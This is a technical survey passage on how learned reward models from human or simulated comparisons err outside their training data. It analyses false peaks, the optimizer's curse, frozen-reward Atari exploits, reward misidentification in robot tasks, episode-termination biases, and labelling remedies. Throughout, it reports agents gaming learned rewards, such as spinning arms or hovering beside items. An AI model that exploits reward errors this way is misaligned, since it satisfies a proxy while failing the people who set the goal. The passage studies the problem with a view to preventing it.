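The corridor shows how much damage linear extrapolation can do. The centred scores of cells 0 to 4 lie exactly on a line, and a network that extends this line gives the scores below.

| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, centred | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Linear fit | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
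| Error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The fit gives cell 9 a centred score of 7, which is 8 too high. It also orders all ten pairs among cells 5 to 9 incorrectly.

Suppose the agent starts in cell 0, takes 50 steps and collects the uncentred reward of each cell it reaches. The best policy under the linear fit is to walk to cell 9 and stay there, which earns 414 in learned reward but only 66 in true reward. Staying in cell 5 instead would earn 240 in true reward, and staying in cell 4, the best cell the annotators saw, would earn 194. If training gradually taught the agent to walk further, its true return would peak when it settled in cell 5 and then fall, while its learned return would keep rising.

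However, the line is exactly right about cell 5. An agent can improve on the behaviour in its training data only if the learned reward keeps rising for some distance beyond that data, and the annotators would want it to rise up to cell 5. The error begins where the true reward starts to fall while the learned reward keeps rising.

Squashing the scores with a sigmoid, as Brown and colleagues did in Atari, doesn't solve this. It would turn the scores of cells 5 and 9 into about 0.953 and 0.999. The false peak would be only slightly higher than the true one, but in a long enough episode the agent would still do best by settling there.

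### Why training selects the upward errors

The asymmetry between overestimates and underestimates comes from how the agent responds to them, since nothing in the mathematics of ReLU networks makes a learned reward more likely to be too high than too low. The agent seeks out a state whose score is too high and collects the reward repeatedly, whereas it avoids a state whose score is too low and may miss something good.

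If there are many routes out of the labelled region, the learned reward very likely errs upward along at least one of them. Suppose there are ten routes, and the learned reward is equally likely to slope up or down along each, independently of the others. The chance that all ten slope down is 1 in 1,024. Labels influence the real slopes, so these odds are only illustrative, but the agent can exploit even a single false upward slope.

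A learned reward can also look harmless on a sample of strange inputs and still have false peaks close to them. Hein and colleagues trained image classifiers to be maximally unsure about noise images, but a search over small pixel changes could still find nearby images that the classifiers labelled confidently. To reduce the problem, they had to search for the most confidently classified input near each noise image during training. This is a reason for caution about the evidence for plateaus, much of which consists of average outputs on blurred, noisy or unfamiliar images. A low average does not rule out high peaks that reinforcement learning could find.

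However, the agent can find errors only in states it can reach. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* notes that an agent has to bring about a situation in its environment and cannot feed its reward model arbitrary images. A robot arm with a top speed, for example, cannot reach states that require moving faster, however high their scores.

An agent that searches better finds more of the errors in a learned reward. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) survey agents that satisfied an objective as written but not as intended. They argue that a strong learning algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a weaker one would miss, and they list poor generalisation by a learned reward model as one source of such solutions. If they are right, a reward model that is safe to use with one agent may not be safe with a stronger one.

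### Atari agents trained on a frozen reward

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues tested what happens when a new agent trains on a finished reward model. They ran the experiment in nine Atari games:

1. They trained an agent and a reward model together for 50 million steps, with the full schedule of labels.
2. They took the reward model from the most successful run and froze it, so that no new labels could change it.
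3. They trained a new agent from scratch on the frozen reward, again for 50 million steps.
4. They compared its game score with the scores from joint training.

The labels came from a program that compared clips by their game score, so human mistakes cannot explain the results.

The new agent did not do significantly better in any of the nine games, even though it had a fully trained reward from the first step. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The learned return rose dramatically over training while the game score collapsed. By comparison, jointly trained agents that also had labels generated from human demonstrations averaged about 35,000 points in Hero, 3,000 in Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 in Private Eye.

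Ibarz and colleagues released videos of the exploits and attributed them partly to timing. Labels on clips don't show which step earned the reward, so the reward model may be accurate over long stretches of play but wrong at individual moments. For instance, it might give some reward to frames just before the character picks up an item, and an agent could then hover beside the item and collect that reward indefinitely.

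These three games also have few informative labels. Ibarz and colleagues chose them because good play requires long exploration. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, many pairs of clips contain no points, and a tie between two such clips gives the model little information about what earns points.

This result counts against the view that image-based rewards flatten on states no annotator saw. The reward model took four stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels, a high-dimensional input of 28,224 numbers. False peaks appeared even though training included dropout, added noise, and penalties on large weights and large rewards. One likely explanation is that the exploited frames, though new to the annotators, still looked like ordinary pictures of the game, so the network responded to them as it did to familiar frames.

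This experiment supports only limited conclusions, because six of the nine games showed no comparable collapse and the published training curves show one run per game. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* reproduces one of these curves and calls such exploits "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling", but it also points to the many Atari and control tasks in which agents trained on learned rewards did well. In the Atari experiments, persistent exploitation appeared only when the reward model was frozen, and proposals to keep collecting labels start from this finding.

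Other bad behaviour in the same study came from the labels, because the learned reward reproduced what the annotators had favoured. When human contractors supplied the labels, they marked down deaths in Montezuma's Revenge, which the game does not punish, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit after the restart.

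### Accurate reward models that fail

The frozen Atari rewards could have been poor models that nobody had checked carefully enough. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, looked for reward models that pass the usual check and still produce a bad policy. In their simulations, a two-jointed arm had to reach a target, one assistive robot had to feed a person with a spoon, and another had to scratch an itch on a person's arm.

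For each task they trained an expert on the true reward and recorded it acting with varying amounts of randomness, from none to entirely random. This gave 324 recordings, ranging from very good to very poor. They compared every pair of recordings, 52,326 in all, and used the true reward to label which was better. They trained a network with two hidden layers on these labels to learn a reward, and tested it on 1,770 comparisons among 60 new recordings. Finally, they trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each, and averaged the results over three repetitions.

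In the table below, the first number in each pair is for the agent trained on the learned reward, and the second is for the agent trained on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

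In all three tasks, the column of learned returns shows a higher value for the agent trained on the learned reward than for the successful agent. Reinforcement learning therefore did optimise the learned reward; if it had failed, this agent's learned return would be low. Tien and colleagues use the term *reward misidentification* for this combination of low test error in the reward model and poor behaviour in the agent trained on it.

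These comparisons are between whole recordings. A reward model can rank recordings well by getting broad trends right, so high accuracy may be easier to achieve here than on single states. That weakens the contrast a little, but a developer who looked only at test accuracy would still have approved all three models.

More labels helped some tasks much more than others. As the number of comparisons rose from 780 to 7,140 to 52,326, the success rate rose from 6 to 44 to 60 per cent in feeding and from 4 to 5 to 10 per cent in reaching, but never passed about 1 per cent in scratching. All the extra recordings came from the same source, a more or less random version of the expert, so they added detail to regions the data already covered.

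### How an accompanying feature earns reward

In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun very fast. The true reward depends on the distance to the target and a penalty for strong actions, not on joint speed. But high-reward states in the training data had slightly higher joint speeds than others, so the network learned a small positive weight on speed.

A small weight hardly matters in the data, where speeds are moderate. To take an invented example, let the learned reward be

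r = 5 × closeness + 0.1 × speed,

with closeness between 0 and 1, and speeds in the training data between 0 and 5. Speed then contributes at most 0.5, and can reverse the ranking of two states only if their closeness differs by less than 0.1. On a varied test set this will rarely happen, and accuracy will be high. Now let the agent discover that it can spin at a speed of 100. The speed term alone is worth 10 points, twice what it could ever earn by reaching the target.

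The learned weight can thus be nearly harmless over one range of inputs and decisive over a larger one. Tien and colleagues found this pattern when they measured how the learned reward responded to each input. It responded only slightly to joint speed, but the spinning policy produced an enormous range of speeds. The learned reward still ranked a successful reach above a folded arm, and got the ranking wrong only when the folded arm also spun.

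The feeding robot failed because its learned reward depended in the wrong way on a relevant feature, the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth. Nearly all the recordings approach the mouth from in front, where changing this difference in one direction always brings the spoon closer. The network therefore learned a nearly constant slope on this input. The correct slope reverses once the spoon passes the mouth, but the data contained few examples from behind the head. As a result, the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head, and its learned reward kept rising. The linear fit in the corridor example fails in the same way, with cell 5 in place of the mouth.

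Xu and colleagues give a general condition that helps explain both failures. They prove that a ReLU network can continue a linear function correctly if its training data extend in every direction from the origin. When they held one input constant, or allowed only values of one sign for some inputs, errors outside the data became much larger, even though the function was still linear. They suggest that misleading correlations cause errors in a similar way. If every camel in a photo collection stands in a desert, some combinations of animal and background are missing, and the network may be wrong about them. Similarly, the feeding data lacked positions behind the head, and the reaching data lacked a fast-spinning arm.

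Tien and colleagues also report a counter-example in an appendix. HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the inputs. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward favoured a bad policy, as in the other tasks. With 52,326, it gave the expert a score of 816 and the agent trained on it only 191, so the agent ran poorly because reinforcement learning failed. Linear extrapolation is right for a reward in which faster is always better. The argument for false peaks is therefore weak for tasks with one simple measure of progress, but strong for tasks with a target that the agent can overshoot.

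### Wrong labels and missing information

Human annotators make mistakes, so Tien and colleagues repeated their experiments with imperfect labels. In one version, the simulated annotator followed the Bradley-Terry model instead of always choosing the better recording. This changed fewer than 3 per cent of the labels, since most recordings differed greatly in reward. Test accuracy was at least as high as before, but the resulting policies were far worse. Some models with 99.5 per cent validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5 per cent.

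This result seems to conflict with the theory, in which Bradley-Terry noise is useful because it reveals how large the gaps between rewards are. The theory assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent the true reward. With limited data, a network may fit some of the wrong labels by giving weight to irrelevant features, and those weights can then mislead the agent elsewhere. Measurements of how far the agents strayed from the training data fit this explanation only roughly. The KL divergence between the training data and the agent's behaviour was larger with noisy labels in three of four comparisons and slightly smaller in the fourth.

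Leaving relevant information out of the reward model's inputs did more damage. In one version of the feeding task, the labels still depended on whether the food reached the person's mouth, but the reward model's inputs no longer included the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded in 4 per cent of attempts, compared with 97 per cent when the reward model had all the relevant inputs. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded in 99 per cent of attempts without observing the food, so the task was feasible without that information. Without the missing inputs, the reward model put too much weight on the spoon's position and on irrelevant joint angles.

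The 97 per cent in this comparison is well above the 60 per cent in the main results for the same task, also with full information. A change in the reward network may explain much of the difference, since feeding was the only task that improved steadily with larger networks when the dataset was large. The failure in feeding is therefore easier to reduce than it appears from the main results. In reaching, performance first improved as the network grew, then fell below that of the smallest network. Tien and colleagues also found that a larger reward network could match the true reward more closely on the training data but less closely on the states its agent later visited.

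### Better inputs as a remedy

If irrelevant inputs cause false peaks, removing them should help, and sometimes it does. When Tien and colleagues removed the joint angles and speeds from the reaching task, performance improved drastically, and it declined almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs they left in. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in the feeding task, where the main cause of failure was a relevant input. The robot failed at scratching even with more data, perfect labels and no irrelevant inputs, but it improved greatly once the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether it had just made a proper scratch.

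Xu and colleagues argue that a network can extrapolate well if its designer builds the right nonlinear functions into its inputs or architecture, so that it only has to learn a linear relationship. For the feeding robot, that could mean supplying the distance between spoon and mouth instead of the signed difference. Distance increases on both sides of the mouth, so a reward that decreases linearly with distance would keep decreasing as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the head. But the designer has to know beforehand which nonlinear function matters.

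Forsey-Smerek and colleagues proposed calibrated features in 2025 as a way to get some of this knowledge from annotators. The designer supplies basic features with a clear meaning, such as the distance to a laptop. Annotators then compare two states with respect to one feature at a time. For example, they judge which state better respects the distance to the laptop, given how full the cup is in each. A network learns from these answers how the rest of the state changes that feature's importance. The final reward is a weighted sum of the adjusted features, and ordinary comparisons determine the weights.

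This method addresses the problem of the full cup beside the laptop more directly than general comparisons do, because the annotators' answers are about how fullness and distance interact. In tests with simulated annotators, it needed about a tenth as many ordinary comparisons as the baselines to reach the same accuracy. With five to ten such comparisons, it was up to 15 per cent more accurate. The advantage was smaller when all three features in a task depended on context. Twelve people also taught a simulated robot their own preferences and rated the adjusted features as a better match than the unadjusted ones.

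These are good results about learning from few labels, but they don't show that the method prevents false peaks. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues generated 10,000 states for each environment and split them at random into training and test sets, so the test states came from the same region as the training states. They scored a reward by how often it ranked pairs of test states correctly. Tien and colleagues found that rewards could do very well on a similar test and still lead to disastrous policies. A stronger test of calibrated features would train a robot on the reward and measure where it goes.

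Forsey-Smerek and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling can miss important parts of the state space, and their results contain examples. The network did not fully learn that distance to the stove stops mattering when the stove is off. With a full cup, the adjusted laptop feature was low across most states and missed the small area at the edge where it should have been higher.

Feature scaling can also introduce error. The method rescales each adjusted feature to lie between 0 and 1, using the largest and smallest values that occurred in training. Unless the software also caps values at 1, a feature of an unfamiliar state can exceed that limit, and the excess carries into the weighted sum that the agent receives.

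Calibration also cannot supply information that the state lacks. If annotators care whether there is food on the spoon, but neither the state nor the designer's list of features includes this, the comparisons will train the network to use whatever happened to accompany successful feeding in the data.

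## Which of the two happens, and what an agent does with it

A learned reward can be flat across most unfamiliar states and still lead an agent to a false peak, because the highest score among many states can be far above the typical score. The evidence for flattening comes mostly from typical unfamiliar inputs, such as blurred photographs, while the evidence for false peaks comes from states that an agent reached because they scored well.

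### How selection inflates the winning score

Suppose all unlabelled states have the same true reward, and the learned reward for each one is off by an independent random error. The errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a spread (standard deviation) of 1. Averaged over many states, the errors cancel, so the region looks like a plateau at the right height. An agent that picks the highest-scoring of n states, however, gets an expected error of

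n ∫ x Φ(x)^(n−1) φ(x) dx,

where φ is the density of the normal distribution and Φ its cumulative distribution. This is a special case of a formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, replace the integral with (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which gives these values:

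| States to choose from | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected error of the highest-scoring state | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.9 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that overrates the selected state by 3.2 predicts that annotators would prefer it to an equally good typical state 96 times in 100.

This effect is called the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler introduced in 2006, according to *Valuing Winners* (2026). The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a small example of how it misleads a learning agent. The agent can stop and receive 0, or enter a state with many actions whose noisy rewards average −0.1 with a spread of 1. After trying each action once, it has probably seen a large positive reward from at least one of them, so it chooses to enter. Further trials would correct the mistake, because each one draws fresh noise. A frozen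 reward model makes the same error on every visit, so more experience doesn't average it out.

Selection does less harm when true rewards vary too. If they also have a spread of 1 and are independent of the errors, the highest learned score among 1,000 states is about 4.6 above average, and about half of that excess is true reward. The agent therefore gets a state whose true reward is about 2.3 above average, much better than a random choice.

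The danger is greater when an agent chooses between labelled states with accurate scores and many unlabelled states with unreliable ones. For example, if a labelled state is correctly scored at 2, and 1,000 unlabelled states are all worth 0 but scored with errors of spread 1, the agent will usually choose an unlabelled state that scores about 3.2. If the errors had a spread of 10, it would typically choose an unlabelled state even over a labelled one worth 30. *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations* (2022) proves that picking the highest observed value can be arbitrarily many times worse than the best possible rule, even if the errors are unbiased.

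The more flattening shrinks the reward model's errors, the better it protects the agent. If the errors have a spread of only 0.1 around a plateau at the right height, the highest-scoring of 1,000 states scores 0.3 too high. Making up for a smaller spread takes much more search. If the spread halves, the agent has to choose among nearly 600 states, instead of 10, to find an equally large error.

### Errors that move together

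A network computes all its scores from the same weights, so its errors on similar states are usually correlated. This correlation reduces one effect of selection, the average overestimate of the winner's score. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the winner's expected error is √(1 − ρ) times its value for independent errors, because the shared part of the error shifts every score equally. With a correlation of 0.75, the winning score among 1,000 states is too high by 1.6 on average, instead of 3.2.

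However, the shared part averages zero only across many possible reward models, and a developer usually trains an agent on one. In that model, the shared part could make the reward a point too high across the whole unlabelled region. Correlation also makes false peaks broader. An agent has to stumble on an isolated peak, but reinforcement learning can climb the slopes of a broad one, and an agent with imprecise control can stay on it.

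A systematic error can grow with distance from the states annotators saw, and an agent can find where it is largest without relying on chance. The corridor's linear fit and the feeding robot's reward both had errors of this kind.

The inflated score may not look suspicious either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a decision-maker chooses a treatment t between 0 and 1. The best treatment, t₀, has a true outcome of y_max. The treatment that the fitted model ranks highest has a true outcome of zero, but its predicted outcome is (1 + t₀)/2 × y_max, which is 95 per cent of the best possible outcome if t₀ is 0.9. This happens even though the model is accurate and calibrated on data from randomly assigned treatments, and using separate data to estimate the outcome doesn't help.

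### Conditions that favour each view

False peaks are more likely when the state is a short list of physical quantities, and a plateau is more likely when it is an image. But a strange image may still score highly if it contains features the network learned to respond to, as probably happened with the frozen Atari rewards.

The strength of the search also matters. A few randomly chosen unfamiliar states will probably score close to the plateau, but an agent that trains for millions of steps can select from many more and is more likely to find a false peak. However, reinforcement learning relies on differences in reward rather than checking every state, so a wide flat stretch between the labelled region and the peak can keep an agent from finding it. An agent that explores more widely may still reach it.

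### An agent with nothing to climb

Many reinforcement learning methods adjust a policy along the gradient of its expected reward. With two actions, a and b, and a probability p of choosing a, the gradient with respect to the log-odds of a is

p(1 − p)(r_a − r_b).

If p is 0.5 and the rewards differ by 1, the gradient is 0.25. If they differ by 0.01, it is 0.0025, and learning is a hundred times slower. If the rewards are equal, the gradient is zero and the policy does not change.

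*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves a more general result for language models trained by policy gradient. If the initial policy's answers have nearly the same learned reward, both the learned and the true reward rise slowly. This can happen even with an accurate reward model, because it may rank answers correctly but by tiny margins. It also depends on the initial policy, since the same reward model can give widely varying scores to one policy's answers and nearly equal scores to another's. The starting point matters in a similar way for the corridor's flat fit. An agent that starts in cell 0 gains a point with every step towards cell 4, while one that starts in cell 9 finds almost identical scores in cells 9, 8 and 7.

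Exploration is slow without a reward gradient. An agent that steps left or right at random, with a wall behind it, needs about 100 steps to cross 10 cells and about 10,000 to cross 100. This delays finding good states, but an agent that has already found one can cross the plateau to return to it. If that state gives a reward of 1 per step forever, its value at a discount factor of 0.9 is 10 on arrival and still about 3.5 from ten steps away.

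Rescaling the reward can worsen an agent's behaviour on a plateau, where the learned reward is nearly flat. Some training code divides the reward by its spread in the latest batch of experience, which magnifies the tiny differences that remain there. The agent may then pursue differences that have nothing to do with the annotators' judgements.

### When a plateau attracts the agent

An agent at the edge of a plateau compares the return it expects there with the return it expects from staying in the labelled region. Suppose the plateau's reward equals the average over labelled states, which normalisation sets to zero, so the agent expects a return of 0 there. A constant reward of r per step gives a discounted return of r / (1 − γ), or 10r when γ = 0.9. If the agent can remain in a labelled state with a reward of +1, it expects 10 from staying, so it stays. If the best it can do in the labelled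 region is −1 per step, it expects −10 from staying, so it goes to the plateau.

An agent may also leave when a good labelled state is within reach. If it has to spend T steps at −1 before it can earn +1 for ever, the total is

(2γᵀ − 1) / (1 − γ).

At a discount rate of 0.9, this is about 0.6 for six steps and −0.4 for seven. An agent that needs seven steps or more to reach the good state would therefore score better by moving to the plateau. At a discount rate of 0.99, an agent would still do better to head for the good state if it could get there within 68 steps.

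A plateau at the labelled average should therefore attract unskilled agents most. This includes a new agent trained from scratch on a finished reward model if many of the labelled states came from skilled policies, because the agent starts well below the labelled average. This conclusion is deduced from the arithmetic rather than from experiments.

In the closest experiment, Kang and colleagues let an image classifier abstain for a reward of 0. On unfamiliar images, its predicted reward for naming a class levelled off near −3.5, so it favored abstaining. On such images from four datasets, the rewards it earned were closer to those of an ideal agent tuned on the same images than to those of an ordinary classifier. But the classifier made only one choice per image and could not move to a different image. Kang and colleagues leave problems that involve several steps to future work.

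### Episodes that can end

An agent usually collects no reward after its episode ends. Ending the episode is therefore like reaching a plateau at exactly zero, and the agent may be able to do it just by falling over. The agent gains by prolonging the episode if the learned rewards are positive and by ending it if they are negative. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these tendencies survival bias and termination bias. It concerns agents that learn to imitate recorded behaviour, but the same arithmetic applies to rewards learned from comparisons.

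Comparisons do not determine the constant added to every score, so they do not determine which bias an agent will have. Suppose the corridor had an exit in cell 0. With the centred scores, cell 4 gives a reward of 2 per step, so the agent walks there and stays in the corridor. Subtracting 3 from every score fits the labels equally well, but cell 4 then gives −1 per step and the agent should leave at once. Under the usual normalisation, ending the episode is worth the same as an average labelled state, so agents that do worse than average have a reason to end it. The sigmoid that Brown and colleagues applied in Atari makes every reward positive, which encourages long episodes.

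Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2024). They simulated annotators who judge by regret and fitted a score for each action in each state. One agent then took the highest-scoring action in every state, a choice that doesn't change if a constant is added to the scores. The other treated the scores as rewards and maximised their sum.

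The second agent's behaviour depends on *loops*, stretches of behaviour that end in the state where they began. If the best loop has a positive total reward, even 0.01, an agent that does not discount the future will never end the episode, because it can keep gaining reward by repeating the loop. If every loop has a negative total, the agent ends the episode, because continuing for ever would lower its total reward without limit. Over 1,080 runs, Knox and colleagues found that the sign of the best loop's total, together with whether the truly best policy ends the episode, strongly predicted differences in performance between the two agents. They do not yet know what determines the sign in a given learned reward.

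Annotators can supply some of the missing information by comparing clips that continue past the end of an episode, where every step has a true reward of 0. In 30 grid worlds, such clips greatly improved the agent that used the scores as rewards. They moved the best score in each state closer to zero, where it should be if annotators judge by regret. However, an arbitrary bias towards or against ending the episode often remained.

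*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) describes a related remedy for imitation learning. An extra input marks the state after the end of an episode, and the network learns a reward for that state like any other. If this reward is −1 and the discount rate is 0.9, the return from the last step is that step's reward minus 9. The same idea could work with comparisons if annotators compared, say, a fallen robot with a standing one.

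Experimenters often avoid the problem by giving every episode the same length. The documentation of imitation, a software library for learning rewards and policies from human data, includes a warning headed "Variable Horizon Environments Considered Harmful". The library's paper, *imitation* (2022), explains that such environments have confounded earlier evaluations. But many tasks outside the laboratory end early, and a fixed length doesn't determine how bad it is to fall over. A robot that falls early lies on the floor until time runs out, collecting whatever reward the model gives for lying there.

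### Maps of learned rewards

In very small environments, researchers can plot the learned reward of every state. These maps show what kinds of error remain after a reward model is trained on comparisons. They have only two coordinates, though, so they are little help in judging whether rewards based on images flatten.

In *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2022) used an 8 by 8 grid in which the agent should walk from one corner to the opposite one as quickly as possible. They trained a reward with PEBBLE, an established method, on 40 simulated comparisons of eight-step clips. The learned reward correctly fell with distance from the goal, but it was positive everywhere, whereas the true reward is negative, and the agent did not learn to reach the goal. When Verma and Metcalf forced the learned reward to lie between −1 and 0, the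 agent learned the best policy. Survival bias probably explains this, since an agent with positive rewards gains by delaying its arrival. PEBBLE also succeeded without this change once it had 96 comparisons, so the wrong sign was not inevitable.

Human labels produced a different error in a simulated maze. Ward, Belardinelli and Toni (2022), in *Argumentative Reward Learning*, generated 100 random 20-step clips with random starting points and asked a person to choose between two of them at a time. The reward model trained on 100 of these choices gave high rewards for moving down near the agent's starting point. The agent learned to move down and did nothing else.

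Ward and colleagues then got 4,115 comparisons from the same labels by grouping clips that stay close together throughout and extending each human choice to similar pairs. The table shows the results after 15 minutes of policy training, averaged over three runs.

| Source of the reward | Accuracy on test comparisons | Agent's final distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human comparisons | 80% | 0.97 |
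| The same 100, extended | 85% | 0.69 |
| 200 human comparisons | 90% | 0.93 |
| The same 200, extended | 89% | 0.50 |
| True reward | – | 0.65 |

The two reward models trained on 200 human comparisons were about equally accurate, but the agent trained with one of them finished much closer to the goal. Distance is only a rough measure, because the path through a maze can temporarily lead away from the goal. Still, Ward and colleagues judged that the agents trained on the unextended human labels did not move through the maze in any meaningful way.

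This failure fits neither view neatly. The clips began all over the maze, so the agent did not have to travel far from the labelled region to find the error. The more likely cause is that 100 labels on 20-step clips are too few to show which steps made a clip preferable, and Ward and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting. The error did so much damage because it lay near the start and gave the agent no reason to go further, so the quality of the reward elsewhere in the maze hardly mattered.

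Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, mapped the reward for every move in a 10 by 10 grid. Some changes to a reward never alter the ranking of policies, so a learned reward can look messy but be harmless. Jenner and Gleave therefore searched for the simplest reward that ranked policies the same way. Even after this simplification, the rewards learned from simulated comparisons looked very noisy, and the goal stood out only slightly better than before. The remaining noise is probably error rather than harmless variation.

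That reward model stored a separate number for each move, so it could not generalise from one move to another as a neural network does. Its map is therefore poor evidence about extrapolation, but its errors are closer than a network's would be to the independent errors assumed in the selection calculation. There were about 500 moves to choose from, and the largest of 500 independent errors would be about three times their spread.

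Reward models learned from comparisons can also give mistakenly high rewards to states that the agent often passes through on the way to better ones. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) found this error when it mapped rewards learned from different kinds of simulated feedback, including 256 comparisons of behaviour, in a 10 by 10 grid with a trap. The comparisons covered the grid more broadly than demonstrations did. Ratings of whole runs identified the goal reliably but revealed little about the states around it. Combining all the feedback types recovered the true reward well.

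The error probably occurs because good runs pass through the halfway states, which then share the credit for reaching the goal. An agent trained on such a reward might stop halfway, in a state the annotators had seen many times. Annotators who compared single states could correct this directly by comparing a halfway state with the goal.

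## The case for collecting new comparisons where the agent goes

The best argument for collecting new comparisons where the agent goes is that an agent in training is good at finding false peaks in the learned reward, because it goes wherever the score is highest. Once somebody knows where a false peak is, a single comparison can correct it. Annotators can then focus on the errors the agent would exploit, and nobody has to predict how the network extrapolates or guess which unlabelled states will matter. More labels from the old region are a poor substitute, and in Tien and colleagues' experiments they did little to improve reaching or scratching.

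To test whether the timing of labels matters, Christiano and colleagues ran a variant of their Atari experiments in which they collected all the labels at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the rallies became extremely long. They concluded that feedback has to continue while the agent learns. The collapse of some Atari agents trained on frozen rewards also supports this conclusion.

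### One round of the loop

The corridor's linear fit, which sends the agent to cell 9, shows what one round of the labelling loop achieves:

1. The agent trains on the linear fit. In a run of 50 steps, it passes once through each of cells 1 to 8 and spends the other 42 steps in cell 9.
2. The software draws pairs of states from the run. About 70 per cent of random pairs show cell 9 twice and teach the reward model nothing. About 27 per cent set cell 9 against another cell.
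3. Annotators who see cell 9 next to cell 4 prefer cell 4 about 95 times in 100. The reward model had predicted the opposite with 99 per cent confidence, so their answers produce a large loss and a strong correction.
4. The refitted model scores cell 9 below cell 4, and the agent trains on the new scores.

Cells 5 to 8 rarely appeared in the comparisons, so some of their scores may still be too high. The agent might settle in cell 7 next, but another round of comparisons would correct that, and the agent should eventually end up in cell 5.

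Each correction comes only after the agent has visited the state, because the software samples comparisons from the agent's own experience. Zhang and colleagues collected labels every 250,000 steps on two of their tasks and every 100,000 on the third, which gives an agent plenty of time to exploit an error before the next labels arrive. Their single-state baseline also used a quarter of its labels before the agent had learned anything, and collected the rest at a decreasing rate. This leaves few labels for late in training, when a skilled agent is most likely to find a state that the reward model overrates.

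The number of rounds needed depends on how much correcting one state's score also corrects others. Suppose 1,000 unlabelled states have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, and each round corrects only the state the agent is exploiting. The highest score is about 3.2 too high at first. The largest remaining overestimate is still about 2.3 after ten rounds and about 1.3 after a hundred. Repeated rounds are practical only because a network's errors are correlated, so correcting one overestimate also lowers the scores of similar states.

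The loop does little to correct scores that are too low, because the agent has no reason to visit those states and so annotators never see them. Under the corridor's flat fit, cell 4 scores 2 and cell 5 scores 1.3, so the agent stays in cell 4. The loop could collect comparisons among cells 0 to 4 forever without the reward model learning that cell 5 is better. Several methods for choosing what to label are designed to solve this problem.

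### Getting variety into the comparisons

Zhang and colleagues found that their method, CLRVis, sometimes got stuck with a policy that earned little reward. They suspected that the latest policy was producing states too similar to one another. They therefore began each episode with the current policy and switched to random actions at a randomly chosen step, so that the sample included both the places the agent had learned to reach and their surroundings. They did not report a comparison with and without the switch, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

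CLRVis mainly aims to save annotators' time. It displays 2,000 states as points on a map, placing states close together if they look alike or have similar learned rewards. The annotator hovers over points to see the images, draws a line around each group of similar states, and ranks the groups. The software then treats every state in a higher group as preferred to every state in a lower one. Five groups of 20 states would give 4,000 comparisons, though many would be nearly redundant.

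The CLRVis experiments used three simulated bodies from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Reacher, an arm, had to reach a fixed point; Swimmer had to curl into a horseshoe; and HalfCheetah had to stand on its head. In Swimmer, both CLRVis and the baseline quickly matched an agent trained on the true reward. For the other two tasks, the table shows the labelling time each method needed to reach the baseline's best performance.

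| Task | CLRVis | Comparing single states | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 1,330 seconds | 3,345 seconds | 2.5 times |
| HalfCheetah | 1,800 seconds | 12,489 seconds | 7 times |

Zhang and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, that each baseline comparison took three seconds, so the baseline used about 1,100 comparisons in Reacher and 4,200 in HalfCheetah. Three seconds is the low end of what Christiano's contractors needed, and the baseline's simulated annotator never made a mistake, so both assumptions favour the baseline. But most of the CLRVis annotators were simulated too. A person taught Reacher and Swimmer with results similar to or better than the simulation's, but no person taught HalfCheetah, which has the larger speed-up.

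Zhang and colleagues expected the baseline to match or beat CLRVis given enough time, because the baseline's labels were perfect while the cluster rankings contained errors. Instead, it ended slightly below CLRVis. CLRVis may have done better because its labelled states were more varied, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of the number of comparisons.

### Sending the agent where reward models disagree

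Random actions near the current policy find only what lies close by. A more deliberate method pays the agent to visit states that the labels don't settle. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* calls its version RUNE. It trains three reward networks on the same comparisons and gives the agent

mean score + βₜ × standard deviation of the scores, where βₜ = β₀(1 − ρ)ᵗ.

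The bonus fades as training goes on, so that the agent increasingly follows the learned reward alone.

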